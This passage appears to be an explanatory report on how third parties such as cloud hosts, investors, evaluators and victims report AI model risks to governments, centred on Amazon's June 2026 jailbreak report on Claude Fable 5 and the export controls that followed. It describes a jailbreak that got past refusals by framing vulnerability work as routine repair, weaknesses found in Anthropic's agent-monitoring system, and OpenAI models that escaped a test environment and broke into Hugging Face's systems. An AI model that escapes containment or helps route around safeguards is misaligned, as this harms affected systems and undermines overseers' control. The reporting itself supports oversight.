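# Third parties that report an AI model's capabilities and risks to governments

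## Who learns what an AI model can do, and what counts as reporting it

In June 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns about Anthropic's newest AI models with senior US officials, according to one person familiar with the matter cited in the Reuters article *Amazon likely voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown*. The same week, a government order led Anthropic to shut down two models worldwide.

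Amazon did not build those models, but it rents computing power to Anthropic, sells its own customers access to Anthropic's models, and has invested in the company. Outsiders in such positions often know things about an AI model that the public does not know and a government may not either.

The developer is the company that trains a model and decides on its release. A third party is any other firm or person, except the developer's employees and the authority that receives the information. A report is anything, written or spoken, that a third party tells a public authority about what a model can do, how well its protections work or how it has behaved. This includes a phone call from a chief executive to a minister, but not a blog post or a private warning to the developer, though either of these may lead to a report.

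Many of these reports concern safeguards, the measures a developer takes to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Some train the model to refuse certain requests. Others are separate from the model, such as filters that scan what users type and what the model answers, and monitoring that flags accounts that keep trying to get harmful help. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these measures, for instance by presenting an attack on a computer network as a classroom exercise. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful behaviour. Since a jailbreak gives the model no new abilities, anyone who reports one is claiming both that the safeguard failed and that the abilities behind it are dangerous, and the first claim can be true without the second.

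### What each outsider can observe

Seven kinds of third party matter for this subject, and a large firm may be several of them at once.

| Third party | What it can observe | What it usually cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host, which runs a developer's training or sells access to its models | The customer's identity, its use of computing power and, for some models, the text that users send and receive | The developer's code, training data and internal test results |
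| Investor | Finances, plans and whatever else its contract entitles it to learn (its "information rights") | The model's behaviour, beyond what the developer shows it |
| Early-access partner, which uses a model before the public or more fully | The model's performance on the partner's own work | The training, and the model's behaviour in other hands |
| Downstream provider, which builds its own product on the model | The model's answers inside that product | Other firms' use of the model, and the reasons for a change in its behaviour |
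| Evaluator, which tests for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards | Results of deliberate tests, sometimes with safeguards switched off | Anything the developer withholds, often including the model's inner workings |
| Rival developer | The released model's answers, and how they compare with those of its own models | Unreleased models, unless it is also a partner |
| Victim of an incident | Traces of the attack on its own systems | Which model acted, on whose instructions and why |

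Investors vary most in how much they learn. An ordinary shareholder may get little more than accounts, while cloud companies that have put billions into developers can get much more. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition and consumer regulator, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had varying access to model specifications, development methods, revenue and customer numbers, and in certain cases the right to test or sell the core technology. At least one partnership let the two companies place employees in each other's teams. The companies' evidence ends in September 2024, and FTC staff often withheld which partnership had which term.

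Evaluators look for danger on purpose, but developers limit what they can see. Most outside testers get "black-box" access, which lets them send the model prompts and read its answers but not inspect its internals, and they have days rather than weeks for the work, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The testing firm Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Any further access is at the developer's discretion, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also notes.

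This began to change in 2026, when developers first let evaluators work inside the developers' systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two such visits. In March, one employee of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The investigators could not query the model involved, although they were on site.

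Hugging Face is an example of the last row of the table, a victim. A victim can learn that something has happened without a contract with the developer, so it may not have promised the developer secrecy. But its evidence covers only what reached its own systems.

Earlier thinking about such reports gave most of these firms a different role. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early-warning system in the United States, listed developers, contracted evaluators, independent security researchers and government testers as likely "finders" of dangerous abilities. It put cloud hosts among the "defenders", who would receive a warning and act on it, whereas in the Amazon case the cloud host gave the warning.

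### Four kinds of information

The simplest thing a third party can report is the result of its own tests on a released model, which anyone with an account can run. The Amazon case appears to be an example. According to *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (Constantin, 2026), Jassy told officials that researchers had used Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released to the public, to obtain information for cyberattacks. Officials can ask their own staff to repeat such a test. However, the public already has the model by the time it is tested this way. A released model also has its safeguards on, which can hide what it is able to do, as Charnock and colleagues point out in their paper on external access, and limits on the number of requests may leave the tester with too few runs for a sound result.

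Evaluators who test an unreleased model under contract avoid those problems. They may receive a version that refuses nothing and has its filters off, which lets them come closer to the upper limit of the model's abilities. They also learn about those abilities early, which is what a government preparing a defence most needs. However, laws and contracts restrict this information most tightly, in two ways that are easy to confuse.

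A non-disclosure agreement is a contract to keep what one learns from the other side confidential or to use it only for an agreed purpose. It binds the people and firms that signed it. A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, such as an unpublished training method. Trade secret protection can also bind people who signed nothing, if they obtained the secret improperly. Owners often use non-disclosure agreements to protect trade secrets, and making visitors sign one is one of the usual reasonable steps. Information can also stay secret from the public after a government receives it. The FTC staff read the companies' internal documents but aggregated or anonymised what they published to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, and whole passages of the public version are blacked out.

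A third kind of information is other customers' prompts and outputs, which are mostly held by cloud hosts. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, sells access to many developers' models through Bedrock. For Claude Fable 5 and its successor 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, with an exemption for certain customers until the end of 2026, and its staff may read whatever automated filters flag, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Most models on Bedrock need no human review, according to AWS's *Data retention*, but the developer of these two requires it, and customers must agree before they can use them. Developers have no access to Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts, according to AWS's *Data protection*, so a cloud host can hold evidence of misuse that the developer has never seen. This evidence is the words of customers, such as a bank, a hospital or a private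 user, who are not party to either company's secrets. It shows what people have tried with a model, which may be much less than the model could do.

Records of computing use are the easiest information to share with an authority, but they reveal the least about a model's behaviour. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) studied what cloud hosts can work out from data they largely hold already, namely bills and basic measurements of how the hardware is running. From these, a host could probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or serving a finished one, and estimate how many arithmetic operations the job has used. Heim and colleagues class this information as non-confidential. It could reveal a huge training run that a developer had failed to declare, but the host would need to look directly at the customer's code and data to establish what data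 went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

The kind of information matters more than who holds it, because one company can hold all four kinds about the same developer. Suppose a cloud host's researchers jailbreak a public model from an ordinary account. Their report reveals only what another customer could have found. If they get the same result from a version they received in confidence before release, telling an official may break a contract. If they find it in a hospital's prompts, they also have to consider the hospital's confidentiality. The company and the danger are the same in each case, but the company's freedom to report and the official's ability to check the report differ.

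### Required, requested and volunteered reports

The law requires third parties to make some reports. Cloud companies already have such duties outside AI safety. Heim and colleagues note that laws against child sexual abuse material oblige them to detect and report it. A legal duty is attractive because the firm must report when the triggering event occurs, whether or not reporting suits it. The law can also specify what the report must contain.

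Other reports begin when officials ask for information, which companies may or may not be legally required to provide. For its study, the FTC issued formal orders in January 2024 that five companies had to answer. An official who calls a company's security team for advice creates no such requirement. Amazon described informal requests of this kind. A spokesperson told Reuters that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks", but did not confirm that the company had discussed Anthropic. Reuters' source said Jassy raised the concerns. Those first accounts leave open whether he volunteered the information or officials had asked for it.

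A volunteered report is one that nobody demanded. *Coordinated Disclosure* found no general ban on such reports in the United States in 2024, but little guidance on how to make one and no clear office to receive it. Companies also had good reason to keep quiet, because they feared that the government would leak what they shared. Many contracted evaluators had signed non-disclosure agreements and had no protection if they spoke. In some fields, gathering the proof could itself be a crime, since the surest way to show that a model can design an illegal drug is to make the drug. The law has changed since then, but these deterrents still affect which reports officials receive. Officials hear from firms whose reasons to speak outweigh the deterrents, and those firms choose when to report, which official to tell and what details to include.

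A contract can settle some of this beforehand. Charnock and colleagues discuss terms that would let evaluators working inside a developer take a worrying finding to a senior employee, the board or a government body. They would reserve reports to government for particularly serious or unresolved concerns that other mechanisms have failed to address. An evaluator with such a clause could still be making a report that no law requires, but it would know that its contract allowed the report.

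### Why governments want outside reports, and how they can mislead

A developer knows its own model best but also has the most to lose from bad news about it, since a frank report may delay a release or draw regulators' attention. Heim and colleagues warn that authorities depend heavily on what AI companies say about themselves, and that the incentives to obscure results are growing.

Developers can be dishonest about their models, but even honest ones can miss problems. A developer's staff can share a blind spot, which is presumably why one METR employee could find holes in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks. Other outsiders have information that the developer lacks. A victim has the logs of the attack, and a host may have the prompts.

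Early warning also gives governments time to prepare. *Coordinated Disclosure* describes a hypothetical case in which a developer discovers, partway through training, that its model can find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer tells the government, and agencies use the same model to find and repair the weaknesses. When a hostile state builds a comparable model a year later, its attacks achieve almost nothing. The year's head start would be just as useful if the warning came from an evaluator or an early-access partner instead of the developer.

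A third party's warning can be wrong. A tester with only a chat window and a few days may miss a dangerous ability and leave officials reassured. It may also overstate one because it had no time to repeat the test and didn't know what the developer had already measured. Anthropic complained of overstatement in June 2026, saying that the bypass had revealed only "minor" security flaws that other publicly available models could also find. If that is correct, the report may have been accurate about Fable 5 but misleading about the risk, because it didn't compare Fable 5 with other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, so its word alone is not enough to establish it.

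The cloud companies in the FTC study were developing their own AI models, and the staff warned that they might use what they learned from their partners to build competing products. They could also benefit from a report that takes a competitor's model off the market. But they hold stakes in those partners and gain when the partners grow, so a cloud host that reports on a developer it has invested in may be damaging its own investment. A government cannot tell from the host's commercial position which interest influenced the report more, or whether either did.

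A third party's motive for reporting a test result doesn't make the result false. Officials can set the motive aside and rerun the test if the model has been released. If the report is a second-hand account of an unreleased model, they may have to judge whether the source is reliable, at least until the developer gives them access to the model.

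## Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5, June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was available to the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of approved organisations for defensive security work, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anyone who got past Fable 5's safeguards might therefore gain access to abilities that Anthropic had meant only for those organisations.

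### The earlier dispute over Mythos

The administration already distrusted Anthropic when Amazon's warning arrived, partly because of a quarrel with the Pentagon and partly because of Mythos. The first Mythos model, which Anthropic introduced in April, could find unnoticed flaws in widely used software and combine them into a complete attack. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic first gave the model to 12 American technology and finance companies, including Amazon, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a reconstruction for Fortune magazine, reports that about 40 more US software companies then joined in consultation with security agencies.

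The trouble began when Anthropic went beyond that group. It gave the government a list of 111 more organisations, many of them overseas, which the administration approved. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (Kim, 2026) attributes this account to White House officials who spoke to The Washington Post. Gizmodo noted that the Post belongs to Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman. One of the additions was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of links to China. Wired identified it as SK Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom said the suspicion was baseless.

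Anthropic cut the company off before Fable's release. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House said it had threatened Anthropic with export controls over the matter, while a source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had acted without any such threat. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If that is right, Amazon's report gave officials grounds for a step that part of the government already wanted to take.

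On 2 June, a week before the release, the White House issued an executive order inviting developers to voluntarily show their most advanced models to the government before launch. Administration officials later told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order, and Anthropic answered that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, another source close to the company made the weaker claim that Anthropic had announced the date several times and the government had not objected, which would not necessarily mean that officials had examined the model.

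### From release to shutdown

By Thursday 11 June, two days after the release, Amazon's researchers had found a way to get cybersecurity help from Fable 5 that its safeguards should have blocked. That day Jassy told White House officials and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Bessent was leading the government's response to Mythos because attacks made with such a model could threaten the financial system. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of every developer's frontier models, according to two people familiar with Amazon who spoke to Herrera and Nolan.

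Officials then tried to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part in these discussions, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which relays reporting by Politico and Reuters. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the problem was limited and did not remove all of the model's restrictions, but he did not persuade the officials.

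The rest of Friday 12 June went as follows, in US Eastern time:

- **Early in the day:** Officials spoke with Anthropic for hours and failed to get the model withdrawn, one official told Axios.
- **1 pm:** The government telephoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat". It did not say what the threat was, according to Axios's source at Anthropic.
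- **5:21 pm:** Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick that barred foreign nationals from both models unless the government granted a licence.
- **About 10 pm:** Users lost access to Fable.

A senior White House official later said the administration had resorted to export controls only after "begging them for hours to work with us". A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that, before the demand, the government had given no sign that it considered the export of Fable a security threat. Both statements could be accurate if the earlier talks were about the bypass and nobody mentioned export law until the afternoon, but no published account establishes that.

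Lutnick's letter took effect immediately. It applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, and warned of civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* adds that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern and that officials had described the evidence only orally.

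Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. The talks had ended by Tuesday 16 June with the controls still in place. Amazon had stepped back from the negotiations, although it had at least $13 billion invested in Anthropic. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched".

### How the report reached the government

According to GeekWire, the technology publication The Information first reported Jassy's calls, and The Wall Street Journal then reported what he had told Bessent. Later accounts disagree about who started the conversation. Axios published one reconstruction, and Herrera and Nolan published another. Fortune (2026) relayed a third version, from Politico, four days before Herrera and Nolan's article.

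| Account | How the contact began | Whose word it rests on | What else it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herrera and Nolan | Jassy mentioned the finding on a call arranged for another topic, and White House officials encouraged him to take it to Bessent | Two people familiar with Amazon | Amazon had already notified Anthropic |
| Axios | Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report | Unnamed "sources familiar" | At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning |
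| Politico, as relayed by Fortune | The government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model | One person familiar with Amazon's discussions | Fortune could not tell whether Amazon had also run its tests at the government's request |

The three accounts are largely compatible. An official could have asked Amazon what it thought of Fable, Jassy could have brought up the answer on a call about something else, and Amazon could have supplied its written report that night. But it remains unclear whether Amazon volunteered the information. Two of the accounts come from people close to Amazon, who had an obvious reason to prefer a version that makes the company look less like an accuser, as both of theirs do. Amazon said in its own statement that governments seek its advice, which is compatible with Politico's account but confirms nothing about this case.

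Only Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon went to Anthropic first. If so, Anthropic had at most two days to act on the warning, because Jassy called within two days of Fable's release. Anthropic's statement of 12 June neither confirms nor contradicts their account. The company wrote that it had reviewed a report it "believe[d]" to be the basis of the order, so it apparently had the research but had to infer that officials were acting on it.

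In July, members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the order. "It was based on our evaluation of the risks." Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns, according to S&P Global (2026). His answer fits all three accounts, because a phone call could have prompted the evaluation. The evidence about the written report is firmer. Anthropic stated on 30 June that the order came after the government learned of the Amazon researchers' findings, and that Anthropic had since reviewed the evidence with both the government and Amazon.

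The five other companies that called officials are still unidentified. Axios did not name them or report what they said. Techzine's *Amazon warned government about Anthropic models* relays a Reuters source's account that Jassy was among several technology leaders who spoke to the government, but that account names no one else. The five calls would add very little evidence if the companies were all repeating what they had heard from Amazon, rather than reporting their own tests of Fable. Anthropic believed on 12 June that the government had received one potential jailbreak, which makes it more likely that the companies were repeating Amazon's report, though Anthropic may not have known everything officials had been told.

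On 3 August, five senators sent the administration a letter with nine detailed questions about the affair (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). They asked about legal authority, the agencies involved and a developer's right to reply, but not which companies had contacted the government or what those companies had said. The administration could therefore answer every question fully without revealing that information.

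### Testing the claim

Katie Moussouris has given the most detailed public description of Amazon's research. She runs Luta Security, a firm that helps organisations handle reports of software flaws, and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Anthropic gave her the paper privately and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

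Moussouris writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the Amazon researchers used open-source software with flaws already listed in public catalogues and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused a direct request to examine the code for security problems, but complied when the researchers presented the work as routine repair. They then needed several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that test whether a repair works. Moussouris saw this as the model doing what defenders need it to do.

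Tests that use planted and catalogued flaws are easy to score because the tester knows the answers, but they reveal little about the ability that made Mythos alarming, which was finding unknown flaws. The paper could show that Fable's safeguards had let something through, but it could hardly measure how much a skilled attacker would gain. Some press accounts had claimed more. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, summarised public reporting as saying that the bypass unlocked unrestricted abilities such as discovering unknown vulnerabilities and writing working attack code.

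According to Moussouris, the researchers tested their requests on Fable, Mythos and one of Anthropic's older Opus models. Any customer could have tested Fable, but Mythos was open only to approved partners such as Amazon. Part of the paper therefore seems to rest on access that the public did not have. Whether Amazon was free to pass on what it learned through that access depends on its contracts and on US law.

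Anthropic tested the claim by giving the same tasks to weaker models. On 12 June it had complained that the flaws were minor. Its fuller account of 30 June was slightly less reassuring, because Anthropic acknowledged there for the first time that in one case Fable also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify all the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, and the eight it lists include the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

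If those results are sound, the answers in Amazon's paper gave attackers almost nothing that they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself while trying to get its product back on the market, and its announcement doesn't include the prompts or each model's detailed results. The comparison also covers only the flaws in Amazon's paper, so it doesn't show what Fable would have produced if someone had used the same approach on harder code.

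Outside readers of the research came to similar conclusions. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, said it contained "some valid findings" but no unique capabilities that could justify such a response, according to Gold's CNN article, *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs*. Dozens of security researchers and executives signed an open letter against the order. The letter is much weaker evidence about the finding, since Moussouris, who signed it, acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the paper. The signatories could still judge the effect of taking a useful tool away from defenders.

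### The administration's case

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the White House's lead official on AI, rejected the idea that the bypass was minor. He found it "difficult to fathom" how Anthropic could deny the seriousness of a jailbreak that made a "cyber weapon" operable. An administration official told Axios that Fable was treated differently from competing models because none of them surpassed the bar that Mythos had set, so they were not national security threats.

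This partly answers Anthropic's comparison. An attacker who gets past a weak model's poor safeguards gains only a weak model. Fable had the abilities of Mythos behind its safeguards, so even though Haiku could do the same exercise, officials could worry that a technique which produced harmless results from Fable on Thursday would produce dangerous ones after a week of refinement.

Anthropic replied that this gap did not expose anything dangerous. Fable's filters are small AI systems called classifiers. Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably innocent, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and it made the margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model. Someone who gets past a classifier may therefore get answers only to requests within that margin, and Anthropic says this is true of Amazon's technique. A universal jailbreak would be far more serious. According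 to Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding one. Nobody had reported one by 30 June. This is good evidence that no universal jailbreak is easy to find, though Anthropic expects someone to find one eventually.

The officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude. One told Axios that the company knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. A source familiar with the government's thinking spoke of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. Another such source said Anthropic first responded that this was "not a real issue". The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem. Nearly all of these accounts, on both sides, come from anonymous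 sources.

Anthropic had said at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible, and many security experts think this is true of every AI model. But according to press accounts, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. If the government applied that standard to everyone, no developer could release a model as capable as Fable. The complaint that Anthropic reacted too slowly is more reasonable. Even if a company thinks a flaw is minor, it can take the model down for a day while it checks, and Anthropic had declined to do that by Friday afternoon.

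The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, could have given a judgement independent of both Amazon and Anthropic. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both Anthropic's original safeguards and the improved version and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Law firms and journalists have repeated the phrase, but it comes from Anthropic's announcement, which does not include CAISI's data or the dates of the tests.

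Kessler's testimony made CAISI's opinion more important. When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had analysed the risk itself, he said that such assessments were CAISI's function. If Anthropic's report is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that Amazon's researchers had got past. They may not have opposed the order, though, because even very strong safeguards may be too weak for a sufficiently dangerous model. The public still lacks the assessment on which, by Kessler's account, the government acted.

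### The legal tool

The Commerce Department controls exports of goods and technology that have both civilian and military uses. It usually does so through published rules, but it can also send a company a private "is informed" letter saying that a certain export now needs a licence. Commerce has used these letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. A letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented. Commerce can issue these letters quickly because it doesn't have to consult the public. Kessler said it also doesn't need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, and that no such review took place in this case.

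The order applied to people inside the United States under the "deemed exports" rule, by which a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A typical case would be a foreign engineer reading controlled designs in a US office. Lutnick applied the same reasoning to a foreign national typing a question into Fable.

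His letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that Mythos's reported abilities gave the concern about military intelligence some factual basis. But the regulation covers only particular countries, while the order applied equally to Canadians and Russians, whatever their jobs.

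A more basic difficulty is that using a model may not count as receiving its technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably doesn't. A user gets answers but never sees the source code or the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which could be copied and run elsewhere. Commerce said in 2016 that technology is not released merely because someone could access it. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that those opinions are still on Commerce's website. Congress has been considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now.

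Commerce could reply that a model's answers let others copy its abilities through distillation, in which a rival asks the model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard essay responds that engineers can sometimes work back from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules expressly exclude finished programs from deemed exports. If that risk doesn't turn a program into a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should do so for a chatbot.

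Legal opinion was divided. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, wrote in Lawfare that the order had "at least a facially plausible legal framework", unlike the government's earlier measures against Anthropic. He also said a single answer from a model might count as technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers or items.

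Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research group LawAI, was more doubtful. He told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick had relied on powers never designed for AI systems open to the public, especially those that users reach only through an online interface. The order might also conflict with the First Amendment, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. "The export control letter is on very shaky legal ground," Bullock said. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with staff in Canada, sued to have the order set aside, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

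Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, objected to how the order was made, an objection that would apply even if the order were lawful. In an essay that Gold quotes, she accepted that national security requires officials to use their discretion, but she was struck by "the absence of any meaningful process". Anthropic had no formal opportunity to see the evidence or answer it before the order took effect. It could argue by telephone, but officials described the third party's research to it only verbally.

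The case is hard to reconcile with the executive order of 2 June, which disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Ten days later, Anthropic needed a licence. Kessler told Congress in July that developers now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route. Developers may well conclude that the route is mandatory in practice.

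While the models were still offline, two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick for his legal authority, his technical evaluation and the standard of evidence he had applied (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). The senators who wrote in August also asked whether a company would get notice, a chance to submit technical evidence and a way to appeal. They asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak or a fixable weakness from an unacceptable capability, which neither Amazon's report nor the government's letter to Anthropic had settled.

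### The terms of return

Mythos 5 became available again first, although it had the weaker safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use it (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The exemption covered US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Officials could check a short list of organisations by name, whereas Fable's safety depended on how well its filters worked against anyone who signed up. The same day, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request.

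Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned to the public on 1 July. His letter records three commitments by Anthropic: to actively look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and to inform it of malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The specific terms of the commitments are undisclosed.

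Anthropic published its own, longer list of promises. It will give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and notify officials when it learns of a significant jailbreak. If that last promise had existed in early June, Anthropic might have had to decide whether Amazon's finding was significant. Given what it said about the finding that week, it would probably have decided that it was not. Partly for this reason, Anthropic has begun to draft a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

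The technical part of the settlement was a new classifier that targets the behaviour described in Amazon's paper. Anthropic said in its announcement that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop reported a higher figure, 99.9%. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may provide information too vague to help an attacker.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted this when she read the paper, because the requests that got through were the kind defenders make every day. If Anthropic's figure is right, she was wrong that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed. After Fable's return, she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

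When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable in Anthropic's own tests. The block may therefore do little to stop an attacker who wants only what Amazon's researchers obtained. A programmer whose harmless request is blocked by mistake gets an answer from a less capable model. Anthropic has promised to reduce these false alarms but gave no figure in its announcement for how often they happen.

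## What cloud hosts and investors can see: the Amazon–Anthropic and Microsoft–OpenAI agreements

When Andy Jassy warned officials about Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Amazon was already investing in Anthropic, supplying it with computing power and serving as one of its main sales channels. Few terms of their agreements were public then. More became public on 26 October, when Anthropic filed the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the best public evidence of what Amazon bought, because a prospectus has to describe a company's important contracts and the risks to its business.

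### The money

Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that Amazon has since invested about $18 billion and committed up to $15 billion more, subject to conditions. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports $13 billion invested and an option to invest another $20 billion. Amazon's quarterly report also gives the higher figure for money already invested, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Both versions total $33 billion, so the difference may be a single $5 billion instalment, treated as paid in one and as still to come in the other.

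In return, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with AWS by April 2036. It must pay any shortfall, and it can cancel only if Amazon materially breaches the contract. Much of the investment therefore returns to the investor. *Future in motion* (Muppidi and Huang) reports that Anthropic spent a large part of the money it raised from Amazon and Google in 2023 on their cloud services. FTC staff who studied these partnerships found that the deals often required such spending.

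Amazon negotiated from a strong position because Anthropic was short of computing power and Amazon could supply it. Amazon's April 2026 investment valued Anthropic at $350 billion, although other investors had bought in at $380 billion in February and some had since offered more than $800 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). If Amazon could get that discount, it can probably also get Anthropic to answer its questions, whether or not the contract requires answers.

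### Shares without votes

Two days after the June shutdown, Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026) described Jassy as a member of Anthropic's board. If he had been, his call to the Treasury would have looked more like a leak from inside Anthropic than a warning from a third party. A director sees internal documents that an outside investor may never see, and owes the company a duty of loyalty that usually includes keeping its secrets.

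The prospectus contradicts that description. Amazon has neither a board seat nor a non-voting observer at board meetings, according to both Mint and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. The two articles share so much wording that they amount to one reading of the filing, but the filing's opening pages support it. Anthropic's business partners mostly hold non-voting stock, and Amazon has no vote in choosing directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, chooses a majority of the directors. The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes for the other seats once the shares are sold.

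Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined Amazon's partnership with Anthropic in 2024. It closed the case that September because Anthropic's British turnover and the two companies' share of the market were below the thresholds for a merger review, so it did not need to decide how much influence Amazon had over Anthropic.

Amazon's economic stake is much larger than its formal power. The agreement limits its holding to 12%, a limit Amazon can waive but chose not to. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that an amended filing in November put Amazon's holding at 14.7% after the share sale, and at 23.8% if Amazon converted all its convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares. Because 14.7% is above the 12% limit, the two percentages may count shares differently.

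### What the deal lets Amazon learn

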